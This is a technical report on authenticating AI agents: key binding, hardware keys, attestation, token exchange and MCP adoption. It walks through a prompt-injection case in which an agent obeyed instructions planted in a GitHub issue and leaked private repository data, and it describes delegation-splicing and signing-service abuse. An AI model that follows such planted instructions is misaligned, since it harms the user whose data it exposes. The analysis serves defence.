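An attacker who controls only the text that the model reads can get a copy of the key only if one of the agent's tools can read it. In all six cases, though, the attacker may be able to get the model to request a payment, which the agent then signs as usual.

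### How a key in hardware signs for malware

Suppose the invoice agent's key is in a TPM, and the agent installs a package with malicious code. The code runs under the agent's user account and opens the agent's signing interface. It submits a proof for signing that covers a payment to the attacker's account, and the TPM returns a valid signature. The TPM receives only the data to sign and any password the key requires, which the malicious code can read wherever the agent does.

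W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), the draft web standard behind Google's protection for browser logins, accepts this limit, noting that any program running as the user will probably be able to get signatures. The SSH protocol has the same weakness. It doesn't authenticate the programs that connect, so any program that can reach the service can usually use its keys.

Attackers often use private keys without copying them. SSH users can forward their signing service, which lets programs on a remote computer request signatures from the user's own machine. *SSH agent restriction* (Miller, 2022) describes the typical attack, in which a user forwards the service to a computer that an attacker controls, and the attacker uses the keys to log in to other computers.

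Keeping the key in hardware still helps because the attacker has to work through the agent's machine, where the company is more likely to notice. Once the company removes the malware, the attacker can't make new signatures, though proofs made in advance may keep working for a while.

The benefit of keeping a key in hardware depends on registering the key before any malware arrives. Malware already on the machine can register its own key pair, made in ordinary software, and the attacker can then sign from anywhere. Companies should therefore register an agent's key from a freshly installed machine, or require evidence that the key is in hardware.

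### Checks before signing

A signing service can refuse requests from the wrong program. The simplest check uses the operating system to identify the user account behind a request. This keeps out other users but not malware running under the agent's own account. A stricter service can check the program's code signature, which identifies its publisher. But if the agent is a Python script, the signature may identify only the Python interpreter, which can also run an attacker's script.

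Ganesan proposes that the service sign only for processes it launched, which it recognizes by their place in the process tree. This would stop malware that someone else started on the machine. It's less clear that it would stop a package's install script, because the agent starts that script, which puts it in the same process tree. An administrator can bypass the check.

Limiting each key to one service also helps. If the invoice agent has separate keys for payments and for the archive, malware that can use only the archive key can't pay anyone. OpenSSH, a widely used version of SSH, added a similar limit in 2022. A user can specify which computers a key may log in to, and the signing service refuses to sign logins to any others. To make this possible, the designers had to add the destination's public key to the data that the signing service signs. The limit works only for logins, because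 the signing service can't find a destination in other kinds of data.

If an agent sends the signing service only a hash, the service can't distinguish a payment from a harmless request. It would be safer for the service to check the address and method, then build the DPoP proof from them itself. To enforce a limit on the amount, the service also needs the request body, and the signature has to cover that body. Otherwise, malware could submit a $12 payment for signing and then send one for $12,000.

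Human approval can stop even malware that passes the other checks, but only if the person knows what they are approving. SSH's signing service can ask for confirmation before each use of a key. Miller writes that people seldom turn this on, and that an attacker can get past it by sending a request when the user is about to log in anyway. The confirmation window didn't show which computer the login was for, so the user couldn't tell the attacker's request from their own.

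Malicious code on the machine may also be able to fake a click in the agent's own confirmation window. The IETF (2026) draft therefore forbids agents from treating such a confirmation as sufficient authorization. Instead, the login server should request the user's approval through a separate channel, such as an app on their phone. Too many requests would lead people to approve without reading, so if the invoice agent pays 200 bills a night, the company might require approval only for new payees and large amounts.

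### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's November 2026 proposal combines most of these checks. Its Agent Authenticator is a background program, separate from the agent, that keeps a different key for each service in secure hardware. It's meant to give agents the protection of passkeys without a human gesture for every login.

The design has four assurance levels, which let a service set a minimum without having to understand every manufacturer's hardware:

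| Level | Where the key is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | In ordinary software | A file |
| AL1 | In a key store without hardware isolation, or the agent relies only on the cloud platform's identity for it | An operating-system key store |
| AL2 | In dedicated secure hardware, while other software on the machine can still interfere with the agent | TPM, Secure Enclave |
| AL3 | In hardware that also isolates the agent's code and records which software started | Confidential virtual machine |

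Levels such as AL2 and AL3 describe how well a key is protected against copying, not how carefully the authenticator checks requests. An AL3 agent that installs a malicious package could therefore do more harm than an AL2 agent whose every payment needs approval. A service could, for example, require both AL2 and human approval for publishing software.

To register the invoice agent with the payments service, the company would go through these steps:

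1. The runtime, which is the program that launches the agent and manages its connections, asks the payments service to register a key. The service returns a challenge.
2. The authenticator creates a key pair for this service only, along with signed evidence that the private key is in secure hardware.
3. It shows the finance manager a mandate in plain language. This is a document that lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date.
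4. The manager signs the mandate with a passkey. The passkey signs a hash of the mandate in place of the usual random challenge, so ordinary passkeys work.
5. The payments service checks the evidence, the mandate and the manager's signature, and stores the agent's public key.

After that, the agent can log in without the manager. The authenticator checks that the mandate is still valid and allows the requested action. If the action needs approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the manager's phone, and the approval covers only that request. The payments service repeats the checks and issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key with DPoP.

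The model can't choose which service a signature is for, because the runtime takes the destination from the encrypted connection, much as a browser does for passkeys. Suppose a fake invoice leads the model to try to pay through `payments-example.net`, a copy of the real site. The authenticator has no key for that address, so the agent can't log in there. A fake invoice could still lead the model to pay a criminal's account through the real service, unless the mandate restricts the payees.

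Each login also includes a counter that must always increase. A repeated or lower value suggests that someone has cloned the key, so the service revokes it. But if the agent logs in twice at almost the same moment and the messages arrive in the wrong order, the service would receive the lower value last and revoke the key by mistake. An implementation would have to prevent this, or the agent could be locked out in the middle of a payment run.

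Based on incident reports, Ganesan expects that the design would have blocked the Nx theft, because there would have been no credentials on disk, and the Shai-Hulud worm, because a person would have had to approve each new package version. The Agent Authenticator is a design with an informal security analysis, and nobody has yet fully implemented it or measured its performance.

### 1Password's local broker

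Culea (2026), in *Delegated authority, running locally*, describes a similar design from 1Password, the maker of a password manager. It is for agents that run on a person's own computer, such as coding assistants. The 1Password app acts as a broker and keeps one private key in the Secure Enclave or TPM, while the agent has no long-lived key at all. When the agent needs access, the process is as follows:

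1. The broker checks the code signature of the program that is asking.
2. It signs a token with the agent's identity, which lasts at most ten minutes.
3. The login server exchanges this token, together with proof that the user has logged in, for an access token that names both the user and the agent.
4. A separate gateway attaches the access token to each request, so that the model never sees it.

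The two designs differ in what a thief can do with a stolen token. In Ganesan's design, malware that reads a token from memory also needs signatures from the authenticator to use it. In 1Password's design, the hardware key protects only the first step. The access token is a bearer token, so a thief could use it from another computer for about 15 minutes. Each action also needs a second token, which specifies the action and lasts about a minute, but a thief with the access token might be able to request one. Culea acknowledges that other programs under the same user account could read tokens from memory, and relies on short lifetimes to limit the damage.

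1Password has built more of its design than Ganesan has. Its product for Claude already checks code signatures, has the person approve each request, and grants access only for a short time. It doesn't yet include the exchange at the login server or the tokens for individual actions. The design also needs a person at the keyboard, so it would suit a bookkeeper's assistant better than an invoice agent that works overnight. The manager signs Ganesan's mandate in advance, so it covers the overnight agent.

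### How an issuer can learn where a key is

A public key and the signatures it verifies look the same whether the private key is in a TPM or a text file. The confirmation claim in a token therefore identifies the key the payments service should expect, but doesn't show how well the private key is protected. Campbell and colleagues forbid services from inferring hardware protection from a Workload Identity Token alone.

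Attestation is signed evidence about the hardware or software in which a key or program resides. For a key in a TPM, it works roughly like this:

1. The issuer sends a challenge.
2. The TPM generates the agent's key pair. It then signs a statement with a second key, which the manufacturer or another trusted party has certified. The statement contains the agent's public key, the challenge and the fact that the private key can't leave the chip.
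3. The issuer checks the signature and traces the certificate back to a manufacturer it trusts.
4. It checks that the public key in the statement is the one the agent wants in its credential, and asks for proof of possession as usual.

Without step 4, malware could present genuine evidence for a key in the TPM and then register a different key from a file.

The payments service still needs to learn the result. The issuer could record an assurance level in the token or promise to issue tokens only for keys in hardware. Either way, the service has to trust the issuer unless it also receives the evidence and checks it itself. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that an issuer could use such evidence to decide how long a credential lasts. For example, an agent with its key in a file might get a one-hour credential, and an agent with its key in a TPM might get a one-day credential.

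Attestation of a key doesn't show which program is using it. As Ganesan notes, most desktop operating systems can't provide evidence of which process asked for a signature. A confidential virtual machine comes closer, because its evidence covers the software it started with. But this evidence describes the machine at one moment, so it may not cover a package the agent installs later.

### What attestation costs

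Attestation can make an agent easier to track, because services that receive evidence from the same chip may recognize the device even when the agent uses a different key with each of them. Ganesan would send services only the assurance level, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For browsers, the W3C draft avoids the problem by giving websites no guarantee about the device, so a website can't tell whether a new key is in hardware. This is reasonable for people's browsers, but a company has little reason to hide its invoice agent's server from its own payments service.

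A key that can't leave a chip can't move with the agent. If the server breaks, the key is lost, and the agent has to register a new one with the issuer and with any service that pinned the old one. If copies of the agent run on several servers, each copy needs its own key and registration. When an agent moves from a laptop to the cloud, Ganesan's design gives it a new key and a mandate no broader than the old mandate. Kasselman and colleagues recommend hardware protection where it is available but don't require it, so that agents without it can use the same protocols.

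Secure hardware can also be slow. Browsers that follow the W3C draft use the hardware key only to renew a short-lived cookie. An agent could similarly use its hardware key to renew its credential and a temporary key in memory to sign requests. If the chip takes 100 milliseconds per signature, renewing the credential twice an hour takes 0.2 seconds of signing, while signing 500 requests on the chip would take 50 seconds. However, a thief who copies the temporary key can use it until the credential expires.

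Finally, attestation makes everyone depend on the hardware makers. If a manufacturer's certification key leaked, attackers could pass off keys stored in ordinary files as hardware keys, and issuers would have no easy way to tell. Services that required AL2 for everything would shut out agents on machines without a recognized chip. A company can limit both problems by requiring attestation only for actions where a copied key could do serious damage, such as changing a supplier's bank details, and by also requiring a person to approve those actions.

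## What does proof of possession leave unproved?

A valid proof of possession, together with the issuer's token, identifies the agent behind a request. It doesn't show that the agent is doing what its user wanted, so an agent misled by an attacker can still correctly sign a harmful request. When one agent hands work to another, the proof covers only the agent that sends the final request.

### Five separate questions

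Suppose the payments service receives a request to pay $1,200 to Northside Paper, with a key-bound token and a valid proof. Five questions matter before it pays:

| Question | Where the answer comes from | Does the proof answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sender hold the key? | The signature | Yes, or the sender can at least get signatures from whatever holds the key |
| Which agent is it? | The name that the issuer put in the token beside the key | Only together with the token |
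| Who authorized it? | The user or company named in the token | No |
| Is this action within that authority? | The permissions in the token and the service's own rules | No |
| Does the action serve the task? | A comparison with what the user asked for | No |

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a 2026 draft, puts several of these answers in separate fields. The `client_id` field identifies the software's registration, `sub` identifies the party whose authority the agent uses, `act` identifies the agent using that authority, and `cnf` identifies the key. In the earlier examples, `sub` identified the agent itself because no user was involved.

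The agent's name does not establish which language model it runs. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, notes that a credential stays valid if the operator replaces the agent's model. The agent can include the model's name when it logs in, but it supplies that name itself. A company that approved the invoice agent after testing one model could therefore be dealing with another.

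Permissions are often too coarse to show what the user wanted. An OAuth permission such as `email.send` normally lets an agent send any message to any recipient. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, states that a proof-of-possession token "Proves possession, not semantic task authorization".

### The GitHub demonstration

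Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how an agent with a valid token can leak private data. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting language models to tools. GitHub provides an MCP server that lets an agent read repositories and propose changes through the user's account. The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a small game and several private repositories. The attack had four steps:

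1. The attacker posted an issue, which is normally a bug report or suggestion, in the public repository. It contained instructions for any agent that read it.
2. The user asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent read the attacker's issue, followed the instructions and read the private repositories.
4. It put what it found into a pull request in the public repository, where anyone could see it.

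The pull request revealed the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "always allow". heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private repositories because the server uses the user's account. The attack didn't depend on a bug in GitHub's server.

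Nobody stole a token or a key. If GitHub had required a fresh proof with each request, the agent's software would have produced valid proofs both to read the private repositories and to open the pull request. Keeping the key in hardware wouldn't have changed this, and a five-minute token would probably have lasted long enough for both.

Narrower permissions would have helped:

| Restriction | Effect on this attack |
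|---|---|
| Access to the public repository only | The agent can't read the private data |
| One repository per session | After reading the public issues, the agent can't open a private repository |
| Read access only | The agent can't publish the data through GitHub, but might send it out through another tool |
| Approval for any change after the agent has read text from strangers | The user sees the pull request before anyone else does |

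Invariant Labs recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs. It also provides a rule for its own security product that blocks a call if an earlier call in the session involved a different repository. This rule would hinder an agent fixing a bug that spans two repositories. An agent limited to the public repository could still follow a planted instruction to damage the game's code.

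Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls the combination behind the attack a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Each restriction in the table removes or limits one of the three. The user had permission to read the private repositories and to write in the public one, so a service that checks each request separately allows them all. Surapani and colleagues argue that checks should also take account of earlier steps, and that an agent shouldn't automatically keep the right to make changes after it has read untrusted text.

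Another approach is to fix the plan before the agent reads anything from outside. The survey describes the CaMeL system, which derives the sequence of steps from the user's request and runs it in a separate interpreter. In the GitHub case, the plan would be to fetch the issues and summarize them. Text in an issue couldn't add a step, though it could still make the summary misleading.

Whether an action serves the task can be hard to judge even when the permissions are narrow. Suppose Northside Paper, an approved supplier, bills the company for paper it never delivered. The invoice agent is allowed to pay that supplier that amount, and its key and token are valid. The company can discover the problem only by comparing the bill with its orders and delivery records.

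### Three ways to hand over work

Suppose a finance clerk asks the invoice agent to settle a dispute with Northside Paper, and the invoice agent will use a second agent, the history agent, to look up past payments. The invoice agent is allowed to read payment records and make payments. The history agent needs only to read Northside's payment records.

In the simplest method, the invoice agent shares its private key and token with the history agent. The history agent can then make payments too, and the payments service can't tell the two agents apart.

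The invoice agent could instead forward only its token. A bearer token would let the history agent make payments until the token expires. A key-bound token wouldn't work on its own, because the history agent can't make the proofs. The invoice agent could sign each of the history agent's requests, but they would then appear to come from the invoice agent itself.

The third method is token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define in a standard also known as RFC 8693. Combined with DPoP, it could work like this:

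1. The invoice agent gives its token to the history agent.
2. The history agent sends this token to the login server. It adds a credential that identifies itself, a DPoP proof made with its own key, and a request to read one supplier's records.
3. The login server checks both credentials and the proof, and makes sure that the request doesn't exceed the permissions in the original token.
4. It issues a new token bound to the history agent's key.

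The new token might contain these fields:

```
{ "sub": "finance-clerk",
  "act": { "sub": "history-agent",
           "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" } },
  "aud": "payments-service",
  "authorization_details": [{
      "type": "payment-records",
      "actions": ["read"],
      "payee": "Northside Paper" }],
  "exp": 1796462100,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "(thumbprint of the history agent's key)" } }
```

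The outer `act` names the agent that is acting now, and the inner one names the agent before it. Here is what the payments service learns in each case:

| Method | Agent that the service sees | What the history agent can do | What the proof shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the key and token | Invoice agent | Everything the invoice agent can | Someone with the shared key signed the request |
| Forward a bearer token | Invoice agent | Everything the token permits, until it expires | There is no proof |
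| Forward a key-bound token and have the invoice agent sign | Invoice agent | Whatever the invoice agent agrees to sign | The invoice agent signed the request |
| Exchange the token | History agent, acting for the clerk | Read one supplier's records for 15 minutes | The history agent holds the key in the new token |

With token exchange, the service has to trust the login server about everything that happened before the last hop. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, note that the login server writes the `act` field without cryptographic confirmation from the agent that handed over the work. The field also lists only the agents, not the limits that applied to each. RFC 8693 doesn't require permissions to shrink at each hop, so step 3 depends on how the company configures its login server.

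Sweeney would make this check compulsory. In Sweeney's design, a delegation server stores the user's real credentials and makes the calls to outside services itself, so the agents never have them. Each agent gets a key-bound token that should last 15 minutes and may not last more than an hour. If the user revokes a token, the server must invalidate it within one second and every token derived from it within five. An agent that follows a planted instruction can still misuse whatever access its current token permits.

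### A valid token for a hand-over that never happened

A login server can check two genuine credentials and still combine them into a false record. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a February 2026 write-up, describes the attack. Suppose a clerk has authorized the invoice agent, and a personnel manager has separately authorized a payroll agent. An attacker who controls the invoice agent sends the login server the clerk's token and a credential for the payroll agent. Both are valid, and the standard doesn't require the server to check that they belong to the same task. The server issues a signed token that lists the payroll agent as acting for the clerk, although the clerk's work was never meant to reach that agent.

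Under RFC 8693, services must ignore earlier agents in the chain when they decide on access, because those entries are "informational only". According to the write-up, companies use the entries anyway, for audits and for rules such as a maximum number of hops. Ignoring them wouldn't fully solve the problem in this example, because the payroll agent appears as the current actor.

Key binding stops an attacker who has only a copied credential, provided the login server requires proof that the requester holds the payroll agent's key. An attacker who also controls the payroll agent can use it to supply that proof. The clerk's token can include a `may_act` field that identifies who may act for the clerk, and the login server can refuse everyone else, but this doesn't help if a permitted agent is compromised.

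Sweeney adds a signed receipt for each hop, listing the serial numbers of the old and new tokens, the names of both agents and the permissions passed on. An auditor can follow the receipts back to the user's consent. Because the delegation server signs them, they show that the server recorded a hand-over, but not that handing over the work was a good idea.

Hand-overs between companies need further rules. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) covers how to carry identity and authorization from one organization's login system to another's. The standard was in the final editing queue in August 2026. Sweeney notes that it preserves identity across hops but doesn't limit the actions allowed at each hop.

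### The relational theory of authority

*Beyond Proof of Possession* (Gallo, 2026) argues that holding a key is neither sufficient nor, in principle, necessary to establish authority. In this theory, authority depends on the events that led to a request. An agent could send the same request twice with the same key and token, once as part of a task the user authorized and once because of a planted instruction.

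Gallo describes a task as a chain of steps s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Each step sᵢ has a set of permissions Cᵢ, made up of pairs of an operation and a resource, and a rule ρᵢ about which kinds of agent may hand work to which. The next step is valid only if four conditions hold:

```
PoR(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)    the new step really continues the earlier one
Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ        its permissions are no broader
ρᵢ(τᵢ)           the two agents (τᵢ) satisfy the current rule
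ρᵢ₊₁ ⇒ ρᵢ        the new rule is at least as strict
```

PoR stands for "proof of relationship". Each set of permissions lies within the one before it, so every Cᵢ lies within C₀, the starting permissions. In the GitHub case, C₀ could contain only the right to read issues in the public repository. No later step could then validly read a private repository, even though the agent's token allows it.

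The argument that possession is insufficient concerns what a service can observe. Let Obs(ω) be everything that a service takes into account about a request ω, such as the key, the token and the action. Its decision P depends only on this, so:

```
if Obs(ω) = Obs(ω′), then P(ω) = P(ω′)
```

If two requests look identical to a service but only one continues an authorized task, the service has to accept both or reject both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

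This is hard to dispute, but the result is about missing information in general, and proof of possession is only one example. If the agent uses a separate token for each task, the two requests no longer look the same, and Gallo accepts that a token could carry the missing facts. The argument is therefore strongest against giving an agent one broad token for all its work, whether or not the token is bound to a key.

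Gallo also proves that no request can cause an effect outside its starting permissions, given two assumptions. The first, complete mediation, is that every action passes through the check. The second, causal attribution, is that the system records every effect of a request as part of that request's chain. Causal attribution is difficult for agents with a memory. A fake invoice could lead the invoice agent to save a note, and the agent could act on the note the next night in what looks like a new task. Gallo acknowledges that the proposed checks wouldn't connect that later action to the invoice.

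The theory also takes the starting permissions as given. Someone still has to translate a request like "have a look at the open issues" into a list of operations and resources, and if that list includes the private repositories, the leak satisfies every condition.

To show that possession isn't necessary, Gallo describes a system in which agents prove nothing. The software that launches each agent observes the hand-over and signs a checkpoint, which the next step refers to. This works under seven assumptions:

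- Nobody can forge the signatures or find two inputs with the same hash.
- The launching software follows the protocol.
- It really observes each hand-over.
- It can identify the agent without asking for a key.
- Its evidence about the relations between agents is sound.
- It accepts each checkpoint only once.
- The first checkpoint is correct.

The launching software needs signing keys, so the infrastructure, rather than the agents, must possess keys. Gallo's open-source implementation, PIC-X, instead authenticates agents with keys named in a confirmation claim. Its tokens are not tied to a recipient or to the next agent's key, so any approved agent that obtains a copy can continue the task. Gallo and Radesca (2026) present the same theory in *Provenance Identity Continuity (PIC)*, a set of slides for Nitro Agility, the company they founded.

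Supporters of proof of possession could reply that it was only meant to be one layer among several. DPoP, for example, requires services to check a token's permissions separately. Gallo agrees that proof of possession is useful for authentication and for protecting against replay, so the practical disagreement is smaller than the paper's title suggests.

### What the other layers have to cover

Surapani and colleagues take the layered view and set out seven requirements for controlling what agents do. They rate ten families of mechanism against each one. The table compares workload credentials, the family that includes SPIFFE's certificates and Workload Identity Tokens, with the best-rated mechanisms:

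| Requirement | Workload credentials | Best rating in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each action to a verified chain of parties | Substantial | Substantial, also for tokens that record each hop |
| State explicitly what a user or agent delegates | None | Substantial, for example for OAuth |
| Narrow the permissions at each hop | None | Complete, for capability systems |
| Limit what an agent can learn by combining sources | None | Partial, for information-flow controls and provenance records |
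| End authority in time | Substantial | Substantial, also for OAuth |
| Check each action before it happens | None | Complete, for sandboxes |
| Keep records that are hard to alter | None | Substantial, for tokens and records that cover each hop |

In a capability system, a program can use only the specific permissions someone has given it. Information-flow controls track where data came from and restrict where it may go. Two of the survey's authors assigned the ratings using their own judgement, and at first disagreed on nine of the 70. "Complete" applies only within a mechanism's own limits. For example, a sandbox can stop an agent from deleting files but can't determine whether the user wanted an email sent.

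A check close to the model can use the user's request and the documents the agent has read, but the agent may be able to bypass it. The payments service can enforce its decision reliably, but it often receives only a credential and the agent's request. The survey therefore recommends checks in several places. It found no agreed way to turn a task written in ordinary language into limits that a service can enforce without relying on the model's interpretation.

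### Clones and attribution

Giving each copy of the invoice agent its own key helps trace requests only if the logs identify the key. All the copies may have the same name in their tokens, in which case a log that stores only the name doesn't show which copy made a request. The payments service should also record the key thumbprint. If the agents change keys with every token, the company needs the issuer's records to find out which copy had a particular key at the time.

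Separate keys don't make the copies independent. Suppose the company requires two agents to approve each large payment. Two copies of the invoice agent can each provide a valid proof, but they have the same model and instructions, so a fake invoice that fools one will probably fool the other. Gallo gives an example of a stricter rule, based on whom each program works for. If Bob's program proposes a change, a second program working for Bob can't approve it, but one working for Carol can. This is better than comparing keys, but Carol's program could still make the same mistake if it uses the same model.

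Some agents don't appear in a company's records. An employee might start one with a key that other programs already use, and its requests to services would show only that familiar key. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their environments.

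### Signed logs and intent

A signed log can show which key authorized an action, but not whether a person intended it. If GitHub had kept a signed record of every request in the demonstration, the record would show the agent reading the issues and then the private repositories, and opening the pull request with the user's authority. Each entry would be accurate, but a reader might conclude that the user had decided to publish their own salary.

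A log of everything the agent read before each action would help an investigator find the planted issue. But the log would contain private data and would itself be worth stealing. It would also show only that the agent read the text before it acted, so the investigator would have to infer that the text caused the action.

A person's signature is better evidence if it covers the exact action. If the finance manager signs an approval with the payee, amount and invoice number, the manager can't easily deny having approved that payment, unless someone else used the manager's key. If the manager signs only "pay this month's invoices", the model chooses the individual payments, and the signature can't show whether the manager would have approved each one. Surapani and colleagues conclude that more cryptography can't solve this problem. They suggest involving a person in important actions, or proving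 mathematically that an action falls within the original instruction. Such a proof would need a precise instruction, and "pay this month's invoices" doesn't specify what to do with a bill for paper that never arrived.

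## How widely do agents use these protections, and what holds them back?

Few agents seem to use key-bound tokens as of December 2026. Most published figures concern servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They show that static keys and missing logins are common, but none measures the use of key-bound tokens. The main specifications for using these tokens with agents are unfinished, and switching even one agent to these tokens can require changes by several companies.

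### What the counts show

An agent may need one credential to access an MCP server, and the server may need another to access the service behind it. For example, the invoice agent might log in to a bookkeeping server with OAuth, and that server might read the accounts with an API key.

The most quoted figures are about the credentials that servers themselves need. The security company Astrix collected the README files (introductory documentation) of 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model classify them (Skverer, 2025, *State of MCP Server Security 2025*). About 88% of the servers needed credentials, 53% relied on API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. For another 26.4%, the model couldn't identify the type of credential. Excluding those, about one in seven of the servers that needed credentials used OAuth.

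The percentages are probably based on roughly 3,700 servers, not the 5,205 that later authors, including Ganesan, cite, because about 30% of the repositories did not contain real MCP servers. The sample also favoured popular repositories, and a README shows what a developer recommends, not what users do. Astrix sells products for managing such credentials.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that the company searched public GitHub throughout 2025 and found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files. It confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when found. The number of working secrets is probably higher, because GitGuardian can't test every kind automatically. The company partly blames official set-up guides that tell users to paste an API key into the configuration file, which people then publish with their code. These figures don't measure what share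 of agents use such keys.

Newer studies contacted servers directly and recorded what authentication each one required. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live servers through two search engines for internet-connected devices. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication. Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records. Among the servers that did require authentication, OAuth and static keys were about equally common.

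*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a much lower figure for OAuth. In July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 servers from eleven sources and tested 414 of them. Of those tested, 91.8% had no OAuth. Servers that require a login are harder to test, so the sample probably contains too many open ones. The population also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers confirmed in one round, 41.6% were gone three days later.

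| Study | Sample | No authentication | Static key or token | OAuth | Key-bound tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer, October 2025 | READMEs of roughly 3,700 open-source servers | 12% mention no credentials | 53% | 8.5% | Not counted |
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers | 40.55% | 29.00% | 30.45% | Not counted |
| Padilla, July 2026 | 414 live remote servers | Not given separately | Not given separately | 8.2% | Not counted |

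The 8.5% figure describes how servers reach other services, while the 30.45% figure describes how callers reach the servers, so the difference between them is not evidence of growth. OAuth tokens are bearer tokens by default, so using OAuth does not mean using key-bound tokens. The studies also miss servers inside company networks, where programs may well identify themselves with SPIFFE certificates.

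OAuth doesn't guarantee a secure login either. Zhou and colleagues could fully test 119 of the OAuth servers, and they found at least one flaw in each. The most common type of flaw, found in 96.6% of them, involved dynamic registration, which lets new client programs register themselves. Key binding doesn't prevent every attack of this type, because an attacker who registers a program and tricks a user into approving it can get a token bound to the attacker's own key.

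### What MCP requires

The rules of MCP affect a great many agents. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of its programming libraries at more than 400 million a month. The current version of the specification dates from 28 July 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorization is optional. A server that uses it over HTTP should follow OAuth 2.1, a revision of OAuth that is still a draft. The process is roughly as follows:

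1. The agent's software contacts the server without a token. The server refuses the request and says where to find information about its login server.
2. The software asks the login server for a token and names the MCP server it wants to use.
3. The user approves the access in a browser.
4. The login server issues an access token, and often a refresh token.
5. The software sends the access token with every request, in the `Authorization` header with the label `Bearer`.

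The MCP server must check that the token was meant for it, and must not pass the token to other services. A thief can therefore use a stolen token only at that server, but doesn't need a key to use it there.

These rules don't apply to a local MCP server, which the agent starts as a program on the same computer. Such a server should take its credentials from its environment, usually from variables set in the user's settings. In Skverer's study, 79% of the servers with API keys received them through environment variables.

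MCP needs an extension before agents can use DPoP with it, because MCP requires the `Bearer` label in the `Authorization` header and DPoP uses its own. Certificate-bound tokens keep the `Bearer` label, so a company could already use them with MCP if the client and server both support mutual TLS.

Model Context Protocol's *2026 MCP Roadmap* listed the proposed DPoP extension (SEP-1932) as under review, but the core maintainers were not actively working on it. By August 2026 they had made it a priority. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Roadmap* calls for a new working group on agent identity to finalize the extension and promote its use. The maintainers explain that the current process assumes a person at a browser, but callers are increasingly cloud agents whose users aren't present.

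DPoP could help most on users' own computers. Many MCP clients run there and can't securely store a client secret, so DPoP would bind their refresh tokens as well as their access tokens.

### The AIMS draft

The most prominent attempt to describe a complete system for agents is the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, adopted the draft in 2026 and renamed it `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System, a set of functions rather than a product. Adoption means that the group now edits the text, but it does not imply IETF approval. The July version is marked informational, so it would not become a binding standard even if the IETF published it.

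The draft introduces no new protocol. It combines existing ones as follows:

- **Identity.** Each agent gets exactly one identifier in the WIMSE format, such as a SPIFFE ID.
- **Credentials.** Software such as SPIRE checks the agent's surroundings, issues a short-lived credential and renews it automatically.
- **Authentication.** The agent proves possession of its key with mutual TLS, a Workload Proof Token or an HTTP Message Signature.
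- **Permissions.** OAuth handles what the agent may do and for whom.
- **Changes.** OpenID's Shared Signals Framework lets systems notify each other of events, such as the end of a user's session.

Kasselman and colleagues leave many decisions to each company, including what evidence an agent must provide before it gets a credential, and in what format. They also accept SPIFFE's bearer token, so a company can follow their draft without binding every token to a key. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues noted that the draft's security sections were unfinished. In the July version, the security considerations took up at most about a page.

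Some of the parts are also still under development. The Workload Identity Token specification is a draft, and SPIFFE's implementation of it was in beta in October 2026. Certificates, mutual TLS and DPoP are much more mature, and DPoP has been a finished standard since 2023.

### NIST's position

In an August 2026 blog post, two NIST staff members supported building on existing standards. They advised giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. For companies, they pointed to OAuth and SPIFFE, and added that DPoP can prevent many kinds of token theft. Their advice isn't binding. NIST is also running a project on agent identity, due to produce more detailed guidance, and has published a draft on protecting tokens.

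Consumers' agents are harder to deal with because an online shop has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself. If the customer has given the agent a password, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is developing credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage. Fisher and Galluzzo expect people to keep sharing passwords with agents until the secure method is also easy to use.

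### Moving one agent off an API key

Suppose the company wants to replace the invoice agent's API key for the payments service with a DPoP-bound token. It would have to do the following:

1. Find every program and file that uses the API key.
2. Give the agent a key pair and a way to prove its identity to the login server.
3. Set up the login server to issue DPoP-bound tokens.
4. Change the agent's software so that it signs a proof for each request.
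5. Have the payments service check the new tokens and proofs, while it still accepts the API key.
6. Revoke the API key once nothing uses it.

Until step 6, a thief with a copy of the API key can still pay bills, however good the new token is. Old keys often stay valid for years. GitGuardian retested secrets that had leaked on public GitHub in 2022 and were valid at the time, and more than 64% were still valid in January 2026. Keys tend to spread through build systems, repositories and software images, and revoking one can break any program that still depends on it. On machines infected by the Shai-Hulud worm in November 2025, each valid secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

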